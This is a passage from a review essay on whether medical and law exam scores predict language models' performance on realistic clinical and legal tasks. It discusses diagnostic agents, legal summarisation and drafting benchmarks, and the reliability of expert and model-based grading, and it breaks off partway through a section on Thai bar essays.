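In the harder version, the model started with the patient's history and had to ask for each examination, blood test and scan. Three models could follow the instructions well enough to take part, and their accuracy over all the patients fell from 59–68% to 46–55%. They often settled on a diagnosis before asking for the tests that guidelines require. When given a blood result with its normal range and asked whether it was low, normal or high, they recognised only 24% to 77% of the high ones. An examiner wouldn't think of testing a skill this basic,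 and passing an exam implies that a person has it but not that a model does.

Newer models do far better on the same patients. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DxEvolve, an agent in which a language model orders tests one at a time and decides what to do next. It can run on recent open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, and its best version reached 90.4% on the 80 patients the doctors had diagnosed.

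DxEvolve's lead over the doctors is about one patient in 80, so it is fair to call the result a tie. The comparison was also uneven, because the doctors saw the full record while DxEvolve had to request each piece of information. But DxEvolve could look up written lessons it had drawn from the other patients in the dataset, who all came from the same hospital and had one of the same four conditions.

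Most of DxEvolve's improvement came from those lessons. On a separate set of 400 patients, it was on average 11.2 points more accurate than the same models in the set-up that Hager and colleagues had used, but without the lessons its advantage was only about 2 points. Ren and colleagues didn't retrain the models, so their MedQA scores would have stayed the same. An exam score therefore doesn't measure how much a model's accuracy can improve with the software and information a hospital uses alongside it.

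The lessons were partly specific to Boston. When Ren and colleagues applied them to data from a hospital in China, the lessons added 5 points, compared with 9 in Boston, for the three conditions that both datasets include.

Past cases also helped in *CliniBench* (2026), which used the same database of hospital records to compare ways of predicting a patient's discharge diagnosis from the admission note. Twelve generative models did consistently worse than three classifiers, an older kind of language model that assigns labels instead of writing text. The generative models improved notably when the researchers showed them cases of similar patients. Together with DxEvolve's lessons and the five examples in BRIDGE, this result gives good reason to think that tests without past cases understate how well a model could perform in a hospital.

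Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a study of real emergency cases in which an AI system chose the correct diagnosis more often than attending physicians at set points in complex cases. It counts this among impressive results in narrow evaluations because the cases were fixed in advance.

### Questions from physicians

Many doctors also use AI to look things up, with tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI that search medical literature and write an answer. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared these two tools with three general models in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The comparison used MedQA, HealthBench and a set of questions from real physicians, so it can show whether the systems rank in the same order on an exam as they do in clinical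 work.

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 simulated conversations with patients and health workers. For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of criteria for a good reply, and a grading model checks which criteria the reply meets. In all, 262 physicians took part. The MedHELM paper objects that these lists reward exhaustive, cautious answers, which suit a public advice line better than a doctor's assistant.

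*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 questions from each benchmark. The published study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the published study's HealthBench scores.

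| System | MedQA, 2025 version | HealthBench, 2025 version | HealthBench, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 96.2% | 97.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemini | 94.6% | 90.5% | 79.3% |
| Claude | 91.4% | 87.7% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% | 61.3% |

The general models beat both clinical tools on MedQA, HealthBench and the physicians' questions. The rankings within each group varied more from test to test. In the published study, Gemini led on MedQA with 97.4%, but GPT led on HealthBench by almost nine points. A buyer who relied on MedQA would have avoided the clinical tools but might not have picked the best general model.

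The exam also gave little idea of how far apart the systems were. In the 2025 version, Claude led OpenEvidence by 13 points on HealthBench but by less than two on MedQA, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Vishwanath and colleagues report significant differences between the two groups in completeness, communication and awareness of context, but not in accuracy, which may be almost all that matters to a doctor who only wants to check a dose.

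HealthBench scores shouldn't be compared across studies, because the studies run the test differently. OpenAI's o3 got 60% on the full benchmark, GPT-5 got 97% in the 2025 version of Vishwanath and colleagues' study, and the newer GPT-5.2 got 88% in the published version. The 2025 version used only conversations that needed a single reply, with a consensus list of criteria and GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the published version used a panel of three model judges.

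The clinical tools' MedQA scores are identical to the decimal in the two versions, which suggests that the researchers reused the tools' answers from autumn 2025 but replaced the general models with newer ones. This may also favour the general models.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the journal's reviewers were worried about contamination and asked for the physicians' questions. The researchers wrote 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a pool of 12 judged each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it. The general models still did better. Leaked benchmark answers can't easily explain that result, so this is the strongest part of the study, and two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed agree.

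It has weaknesses of its own. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of those experts, points out that overall rankings favour the general models because those models write more fluently. The company behind UpToDate complains that the sample is small, that outsiders can't reproduce it and that the answers weren't held to a rigorous clinical standard. The physicians judged which answers looked best to them, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the answers match the evidence.

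Both sides also have interests in the result. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence has accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It claims that they asked for access to its system to build a rival product and wrote the paper after it refused. Oermann stands by the study and says that the researchers disclosed their relevant interests. In the 2025 version, Oermann discloses consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini. A later preprint found the opposite, with OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company helped design the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

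Some doctors use both kinds of system. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and was not involved in the NYU study, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

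## Legal summaries and drafting graded by lawyers

Much legal work consists of reading long documents and writing shorter ones. A summary of a judgment has to include the holding (the court's ruling), the facts the ruling depended on, and the procedural posture (the stage the case had reached and what the parties had asked the court to decide). It also needs accurate citations so that the lawyer can check the sources and use them in court.

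A case's procedural posture, meaning the stage it has reached, is easy to get wrong in a summary. Suppose an employee sues for discrimination and the employer asks an American court to dismiss the case at the outset. The court assumes that the employee's factual allegations are true when it considers this request. If it refuses, it has decided only that the claim can go ahead. A summary that reads "the court found that the employer discriminated" misreports an assumption as a finding.

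A bar exam question can test whether a candidate knows this rule, but it would state the procedural posture in its first few lines and offer four answers. Someone writing a summary has to find the posture in the file, realise that the reader needs it and describe it correctly. A multiple-choice score also can't show whether a candidate tends to leave things out, because the candidate writes nothing.

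Researchers have tested language models on summarising legal documents less often than on simpler tasks. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on language models in law. Among the studies of legal document analysis, 12 had models sort text into categories and only five had them summarise it. Kelsall and colleagues complain that researchers often ignore the setting in which lawyers would use a system, and that some use unsuitable measures, such as scoring written text by accuracy.

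### Summaries of case files

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five models with a lawyer who had one year's experience. Each wrote a one-page summary of a dispute in which a customer had found insects in a glass of juice at a hotel. Advanced law students rated the summaries for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness without knowing who or what had written them.

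Claude 3 got the highest ratings, and the lawyer scored slightly below all five models. When the students guessed which summaries were human, 61% picked Claude's and 27% picked the lawyer's. The models still made serious mistakes. Llama 2 invented evidence that the customer had complained on the hotel's website, and on a separate legal research task the models often made things up.

GPT-4's summary was rated higher than ChatGPT 3.5's. The two models ranked in the same order on the All India Bar Examination, scoring 75% and 58.7% in an earlier study, but almost any test would rank them that way. The experiment is also weak evidence about lawyers in general because it used one case, one junior lawyer and student raters.

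*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on much longer material, the real court documents from 100 US civil rights cases. One case file has 14 documents and is about as long as five novels. Legal experts had already written a summary of each case for a public website, typically in one to four hours. A model judge, rather than a lawyer, compared the models' summaries with the experts' on a 26-item checklist that includes the filing date, the parties and any settlement.

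The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 55.3% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries. Of the checklist information it included, 66.6% matched the experts'. The other third could include true details that the experts had left out, since those also counted against the model. Omissions were the bigger problem for nearly all the models, especially omissions of settlements and related cases. A lawyer who didn't know that a case had settled could badly misjudge its value as a precedent.

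The models could find much of the information missing from the summaries. When they went through the documents in chunks and filled in the checklist directly, they recovered, on average, 28 percentage points more of the checklist information than the leading models had included in their summaries. A law firm might therefore get better summaries by asking for a list of key facts first.

GPT-5 had the highest score on the written answers in LEXam, the Swiss law exam benchmark, but the lowest overall score of the six proprietary models in *GAVEL*, with 52.0 against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.4. Style makes up 10% of the *GAVEL* score, and GPT-5 often did not write a narrative as instructed. This accounts for about 1.2 points of the 3.4-point gap. With Gemini's style score, GPT-5 would have come fourth.

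GPT-5's rank also depended on the length of the file. It scored lowest of the 12 models on the shortest files (roughly 24,000 words) and highest on the longest (roughly 380,000 words). There were only 20 cases of each length, so the exact order is uncertain, but firms that handle large lawsuits might reasonably choose a different model than firms that handle small ones.

### Counting shared words

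Software often grades a summary by comparing its words with those of a reference summary that a person wrote. The most common measures belong to a family called ROUGE. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference} + \text{words in the summary}}$$

ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

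Suppose the reference is "The court held that the landlord was liable for the tenant's injuries", and a model writes the same sentence with "not" before "liable". The sentences have 12 and 13 words and share 12, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96, although the holding is wrong. "The owner of the building must compensate the injured renter" would get the holding right, but it shares only three uses of "the" with the reference, so it would score 6/22, or 0.27.

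*Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024) compares automatic scores with lawyers' grades for headnotes, the short statements of legal principle that appear above important Swiss court decisions. Three models each wrote headnotes for 63 decisions. Two lawyers compared the 189 results with the official versions and graded them on accuracy, completeness, clarity and references. The word-based measure ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.26 with the lawyers' grades, as did a model judge, and the other word-based measures did no better.

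These correlations may be underestimates. All three models were the best of their type, so their headnotes may not have differed much in quality. The two lawyers mostly graded different headnotes, so it isn't clear how closely they would have agreed.

Still, ROUGE scores were misleading for Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model that the researchers had trained on other Swiss headnotes. It beat much larger models on most of the word-based measures, probably because it had learned how headnotes usually sound, but the model judge ranked it below several of them. A third lawyer read six of the decisions in full and found that Qwen sometimes cited the wrong law or stated conclusions that weren't in the decision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's headnotes were readable but occasionally contradicted or oversimplified the ruling. DeepSeek R1's were the closest to the originals in coverage but were often too detailed.

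Reasoning models had little advantage at writing headnotes. DeepSeek R1 scored one point higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the model judge, and o3-mini scored lower than Claude. Both reasoning models had beaten Claude on the medical exam questions that Bedi and colleagues used. Writing a headnote seems to depend more on careful reading than on long chains of deduction, so reasoning benchmark scores may not help much in choosing a model for it.

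In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), three law experts rated seven older algorithms' summaries of Indian cases, and their ratings also didn't fit the pattern in the ROUGE scores. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats the inadequacy of measures like ROUGE as a consistent finding in the field.

*BenGER* (2026) is an exception, reporting a correlation of 0.68 between ROUGE scores and blind human grades on 45 solutions to German legal problems, 30 written by people and 15 by models. Solutions to a legal problem probably vary more in quality than headnotes by three good models do. A poor solution may skip an entire issue, and ROUGE can detect the missing words, though it still can't reliably distinguish "liable" from "not liable".

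### Supreme Court briefs

A brief sets out a party's legal arguments for a court. Each section usually has a heading that states its argument in a sentence. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used briefs from US Supreme Court cases to test models on three tasks a lawyer might want help with: writing the heading for a section, supplying an argument missing from the table of contents, and finding the right case to cite.

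Woo and colleagues had planned to check their model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, against legal experts. But the experts often disagreed with each other, and some gave such generic reasons that the researchers suspected them of using AI. A researcher with legal training then rated, out of 5, how well o3-mini and each expert had graded the headings. O3-mini averaged 4.6, and the experts averaged between 2.4 and 4.2. The main results therefore come from o3-mini, which graded them using published advice on writing briefs.

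o3-mini graded GPT-4o's headings higher than the lawyers'. GPT-4o's headings averaged 4.3 out of 5, while the lawyers' averaged 4.0 even after the researchers removed the 43% that scored 3 or lower. On 168 briefs from February 2025 or later, which the models couldn't have seen in training, GPT-4o again averaged 4.3 and the lawyers averaged 3.5. These results are notable because lawyers who appear before the Supreme Court are among the best in the country. But OpenAI made both GPT-4o and o3-mini, and an experienced advocate may have good reasons to depart from textbook advice.

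Strong and weak models scored almost the same on the headings when the prompt had no worked examples. GPT-4o scored 4.2 and Mistral 7B, a very small model, scored 4.0, a far smaller gap than a law exam would show. When the prompt included three examples, GPT-4o rose to 4.3 but Mistral fell to 2.0, so a small change in how a firm uses the models could matter more than the original difference between them.

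The models did much worse when nobody pointed out where the problem was. Llama 3.1 70B scored 4.3 for writing a missing heading when a marker showed the gap. Without the marker, it put the heading in the right place in only 18 of 100 tables of contents, and those 18 headings averaged 2.8. It did recognise that all 100 tables were incomplete, but a model that always answered "incomplete" would have done the same. The count of 18 may understate its performance, since a brief can have more than one sensible place for a new argument. Still, the drop fits Lou and Shin's complaint that benchmarks leave out identifying the issue.

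Finding cases was also difficult. The best search system included the correct case in its top five results only 31.5% of the time. In a sample of 80 searches where the two best systems both missed the correct case, they usually found at least one case on a similar topic. That could save a lawyer some time, but the lawyer would still have to find the correct case.

### The Vals reports

In February 2025, Vals AI published the first Vals Legal AI Report, which compared commercial legal tools with lawyers on seven tasks. The tools were Harvey, CoCounsel, Vincent AI and Oliver. This table combines figures from Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) and Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025):

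| Task | Lawyers | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | Lower than lawyers |
| Researching US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

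The best tool outscored the lawyers by 27 points on summarisation, and every other tool that took part also beat them. So AI doesn't always do worse when researchers replace exam questions with realistic work.

Eight law firms, including Reed Smith, Fisher Phillips and four that are anonymous, helped create a dataset of more than 500 samples. The lawyers in the comparison came from Cognia Law, which Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes as an alternative legal service provider, a company that does legal work but isn't a traditional law firm. According to Legal Tech Monitor, they received what looked like normal client requests and didn't know they were in a study. Vals AI's software then graded the lawyers' and the AI tools' work against reference answers.

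The lawyers presumably worked as they would for a client, which is a strength of this set-up but may also explain their low score for summaries. Lawyers often write briefly on purpose, and a grader with a detailed model answer will count missing details as mistakes. Vals AI later suggested that lawyers had lost marks for short answers in both of its studies. The 50.3% therefore doesn't mean that half of what the lawyers wrote was wrong, or that a client would have preferred a longer summary. In *GAVEL*, by contrast, experts wrote the reference summaries under strict guidelines, and the models left too much out.

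The choice of tools also affects the comparison. Vendors picked which tasks to enter, and only Oliver attempted the research on company filings. LexisNexis withdrew its product from the report's tasks after the report was written, according to Legal Tech Monitor. The company told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the results out of date. The table also compares the best tool on each task with a single score for all the lawyers, some of whom presumably did better than others.

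Elevate's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025) argues that the report gave too little detail about its methods for readers to apply the results to their own work. Elevate sells legal services, so it has an interest in the matter. It also acknowledges that the report didn't claim to settle whether AI is better than lawyers.

A second Vals AI report, *VLAIR* (October 2025), compared ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers from a US firm on 200 legal research questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing where it came from. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

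The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT and the specialist products both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the specialist products scored six points higher for sources. Every participant except ChatGPT, whose average didn't change, did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

Vals AI reports that the AI products' average score beat the lawyers' on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they did better. Those figures would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9). The products' overall lead in the same report was between five and nine points. The margins may have been calculated differently, but they aren't good evidence that AI is usually 31 points better where it wins.

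Major vendors were missing again, and at least one vendor took part but refused to have its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

Both reports tested products built on models, so neither can show whether exams rank the models themselves correctly. Harvey, for instance, makes 30 to 1,500 calls to various models for each request. The second report suggests that the features specialist products add to a model improve its sources more than its accuracy.

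### Clients who leave things out

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, tried to reproduce what clients actually tell lawyers. Their benchmark has 850 questions on Chinese law, based on court judgments, consultation records and cases from law firms. Thirty-nine legal experts wrote the questions and about 12,500 grading criteria, spending an average of three hours on each question. There are three kinds of task:

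- In 60 consultations, a client tells a vague or emotional story that leaves out important facts. The model has to ask about them.
- In 750 case analyses, the facts are clearer. The model has to reach a conclusion and justify it step by step.
- In 40 drafting tasks, the model has to turn a disorganised account into a formal court document for one side.

In the consultations, clients may also misunderstand their own problem. A client might claim to have been "defrauded" when the offence is illegal fundraising, which has different legal requirements. An exam question can include a misleading detail, but the candidate never has to ask a client for more facts.

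Gemini 3 Pro graded the answers. Shi and colleagues chose it after three legal experts had graded a sample, and its scores had correlations with theirs of 0.86 for consultations, 0.81 for case analysis and 0.72 for drafting. These are some of the 24 models' results, as percentages of the available marks:

| Model | Case analysis | Consultation | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.3 |
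| Qwen3-Max | 67.2 | 75.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.0 | 70.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | 78.7 | 68.5 |
| Ernie 5.0 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 47.9 | 17.9 |

GPT-5 and Ernie 5.0 had nearly identical scores on case analysis, the task most like an exam, but their consultation scores differed by 51 points. A law firm choosing a chatbot to interview new clients would not learn of this difference from the case analysis scores.

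Ernie is an extreme case. Across all 24 models, published case analysis scores have a rank correlation of 0.74 with consultation scores and 0.77 with drafting scores. Among the 12 models that did best on case analysis, both correlations fall to 0.14. Leaving out GPT-5 alone would raise both to 0.41, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But the pattern matches LegalScope, where law exam scores were much less useful for choosing among the strongest models.

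There is also some evidence that exam scores predict performance on legal work. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, which led the two parts of LEXam, also have the highest overall scores on PLawBench. Their order is less certain because GPT-5.2's average drafting score is given as 68.6, but its separate scores for plaintiffs' and defendants' documents, 58.3 and 63.4, average 60.8. If 60.8 is correct, GPT-5 comes first overall. Many of the PLawBench researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but no Qwen model came in the overall top five.

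In the case analyses, the models were good at setting out the facts but poor at citing the law. The best scores were 91.9 for facts and 53.6 for statutes. Some models, including GPT-5.2, cited laws that were no longer in force. On LegalScope's Chinese court cases, models also scored lower for citations than for argument.

Nearly all the models did worse when drafting for plaintiffs than for defendants. Shi and colleagues attribute this to "blind compliance". If a client asked to sue but had no right to bring the case, or wanted to file in the wrong court, the model often wrote the document anyway. A human lawyer would be expected to object. Exams rarely test whether a candidate would object to a client's instructions, because candidates get marks for answering the question.

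Detailed grading criteria can change a score considerably. In one example, a model was asked how to divide lottery winnings between a couple who had divorced on paper but kept living together. It correctly concluded that each should get half. A grader without detailed criteria gave the answer 76.5 out of 80. With the criteria, the same answer got 49, partly because it didn't explain why the couple had divorced and missed a relevant statute. The answer might have satisfied a client who only wanted to know how much money to expect, but a lawyer preparing for court would need the missing parts.

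### Longer assignments

Newer benchmarks test agents, which work through an assignment in many steps and can use tools such as search. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) sorts the mistakes that agents make under Chinese law into detailed categories. The procedural mistakes include choosing the wrong court, getting a deadline wrong, recommending the wrong kind of appeal, and confusing the dismissal of a lawsuit with the dismissal of a claim. A client whose lawsuit is dismissed on procedural grounds may be able to fix the problem and sue again, while dismissal of the claim means the client has lost on the substance.

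Some of these mistakes can ruin a case on their own. If an agent analyses a contract dispute perfectly but thinks the client has 30 days to appeal instead of 15, the client could miss the deadline and lose the right to appeal, whereas an exam would deduct one mark.

Thomson Reuters has also started testing its CoCounsel product on longer work. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks, each estimated to take a lawyer six hours. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, so the evaluation isn't independent. Tasks this long are very different from an exam, because an early mistake, such as misreading a contract clause, can spoil everything that follows. The bar exam's 200 multiple-choice questions also take six hours, but a wrong answer to one doesn't affect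 the others.

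## How reliable expert and automatic grading are

Most of the evidence on legal and clinical work depends on grades, and graders disagree. If the grades are unreliable, an exam that predicts good work can look as if it doesn't.

### How noise weakens a correlation

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. It runs from 0 to 1. When scores are unreliable, the correlation between an exam and a piece of work comes out too low:

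$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{exam}} \times R_{\text{work}}}$$

The two *R*s are the reliabilities, and the true *r* is the correlation that error-free scores would give.

Suppose the true correlation between a medical exam and the quality of visit notes is 0.80. The exam has hundreds of questions with fixed answers, so its reliability is 0.95. One clinician grades the notes, with a reliability of 0.40. The observed correlation is then 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.40), or 0.49. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be only 0.62.

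More graders would help. The average of *n* independent graders has a reliability of

$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1 + (n-1)R}$$

With six clinicians, the reliability of the grades rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and the observed correlation rises from 0.49 to 0.70.

Averaging over many answers has a similar effect, so a model's average score can be reliable even if the individual grades aren't. In LegalScope, the agreement between automatic and lawyers' grades on single answers was 0.910 for the exam but only 0.312 for casework. Even so, the exam's correlation with average casework scores was almost the same with either set of grades.

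Noise lowers reliability most when the models are similar in quality. If the variance in true quality is nine times the error variance, reliability is 0.90. Among models with half the standard deviation in true quality and the same error variance, it falls to 0.69.

The formula accounts only for random, independent errors. A grader who is equally generous to everyone doesn't change the correlation, but one who favours a certain style in both exam answers and casework can raise it.

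### How far clinicians and lawyers agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether a model's reply met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. That may sound low, but they marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

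$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Most cases had two graders. If we assume they all did, kappa is about 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria account for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% mainly to disagreement about particular cases, but it must also include real differences between good and bad replies, because their analysis has no separate term for the reply.

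Missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's message more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A benchmark with clearer questions might therefore get more consistent grades, but it would be less realistic, since patients often leave things out.

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. Their overall scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. Borgohain and Mariathas report that clinicians' ratings on MedHELM's free-text tasks had an intraclass correlation (a common estimate of reliability) of 0.43, close to the 0.40 in the example above.

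Kappa can be low even when grading is careful. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found high raw agreement but lower chance-corrected agreement on two small models' answers. Physicians judged most of those answers wrong, so they would often have agreed by chance.

Law examiners also disagree a lot. *BenGER* cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' law exams in Germany. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale, where 4 is a pass. In *BenGER*'s own data, the highest and lowest grades for a solution were on average 24 points apart out of 100. The reviewers' pooled grades still had a reliability of 0.84. If that figure is for the average of the three blind reviews each solution received, a single review would have a reliability of about 0.64.

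### Rubrics or comparisons

Graders can score a document against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. They can also use comparative judgement, in which they choose the better of two documents and a statistical model turns many such choices into a ranking. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause and preparing questions for a first client interview. The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company that employs one of the researchers.

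Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents and was prompted to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including completeness, precision and nuance. The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents, one from each level, or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

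| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that fit the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations pool the judgements of many lawyers, so the difference is much larger in the first row than in the second. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. If each lawyer has a 67% chance of picking the intended document, a majority of 17 lawyers will pick it about 93% of the time. A panel can therefore order the documents well even though a single lawyer often gets a pair wrong.

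The intended order may not be the true order of quality. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare documents from neighbouring levels, it preferred the higher-level document only 67 to 69% of the time. An attorney with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic, but lawyers with at least 20 years in practice picked the intended document only 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. Either the senior lawyers were worse judges, or they valued something the prompts didn't include.

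Length is a bigger problem, because the "excellent" documents were typically twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. Always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

To investigate, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 comparisons. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose length adds *L* points to the win rate when the excellent document is longer and subtracts *L* when it is shorter, while its other merits add *Q* both times:

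$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was linked to length. At equal length, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time. That is a little above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the lawyers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengthened documents. A preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses.

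The rubrics' poor result may also reflect how similar the documents were. When documents from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they got the same marks about three-quarters of the time. A rubric mostly checks whether a document contains what the task requires, and three drafts by the same strong model may all contain it. Rubrics can separate models that differ more, as they did on PLawBench's drafting tasks.

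Because one model wrote everything, JudgmentBench can't show which method ranks different models better. It shows that pooled comparisons can quickly detect small overall differences, but not how much those differences reflect legal quality.

### Where model judges track experts

Model judges are most reliable when they have something definite to check. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did tasks such as finding where a diagnosis appeared in a list. A clinician checked its work and found a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96, so few of its findings were wrong and it missed little.

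Model judges can also grade exam answers fairly well when given a reference solution. On *BenGER*'s German law problems, GPT-5.4-mini's grades correlated at 0.76 with the blind reviewers' average grades. The average difference was only 0.01 points out of 100, so the model was about as strict as the reviewers overall.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that model judges agreed with experts at rates of 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. These rates don't correct for chance agreement. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) compared a model judge with physicians on clinical intake notes and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset, depending on the scoring scheme.

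A model judge sometimes agrees with experts more closely than other experts do. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a group of model judges and a second human panel with the original expert panel. For clinical reasoning, the rank correlation with the original panel was 0.66 for the model judges and 0.44 for the second panel. For safety, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.50. The second panel graded only 30 cases, so its figures are uncertain.

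### The Polish appeal-board exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has a multiple-choice test and a written part in which the candidate decides a case and drafts the judgment. The official examining committee marked the written part, and GPT-4o then marked it using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

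| Candidate | Multiple choice | Written part, committee | Written part, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |

(Claude ran out of time on the multiple-choice test and got 20 of the 30 questions it answered right.)

The pass mark for the written part is 50, so all three models failed by the committee's marks but passed comfortably by GPT-4o's. The two graders gave similar marks for language. For the use of legal provisions, however, the committee gave every model 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each one 28. The models had cited laws that didn't exist or didn't apply. The committee members admitted that they too had found the judgments convincing at first glance.

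The exam's multiple-choice test was also a poor predictor of scores on the judgment. GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a small Polish model, were four points apart on the test but 29 points apart on the judgment.

The study is small, with one case and three candidates, and GPT-4o is an old model to use as a judge. The committee probably knew it was marking AI work, which may have made it stricter. But strictness alone can't explain why GPT-4o missed the difference between Bielik's work and GPT-4.1's.

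### The Thai bar essays

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) included newer AI judges. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers. Each grader had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

The examiners' grades had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36. This measure, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle numerical grades from several people. Three leading models reached 0.77. Almost all of the gap came from three answers to one question about when a director's acts bind a company. The candidates reached the right result but didn't cite the section that decides it, which protects outsiders who act in good faith. The grades were out of 10:

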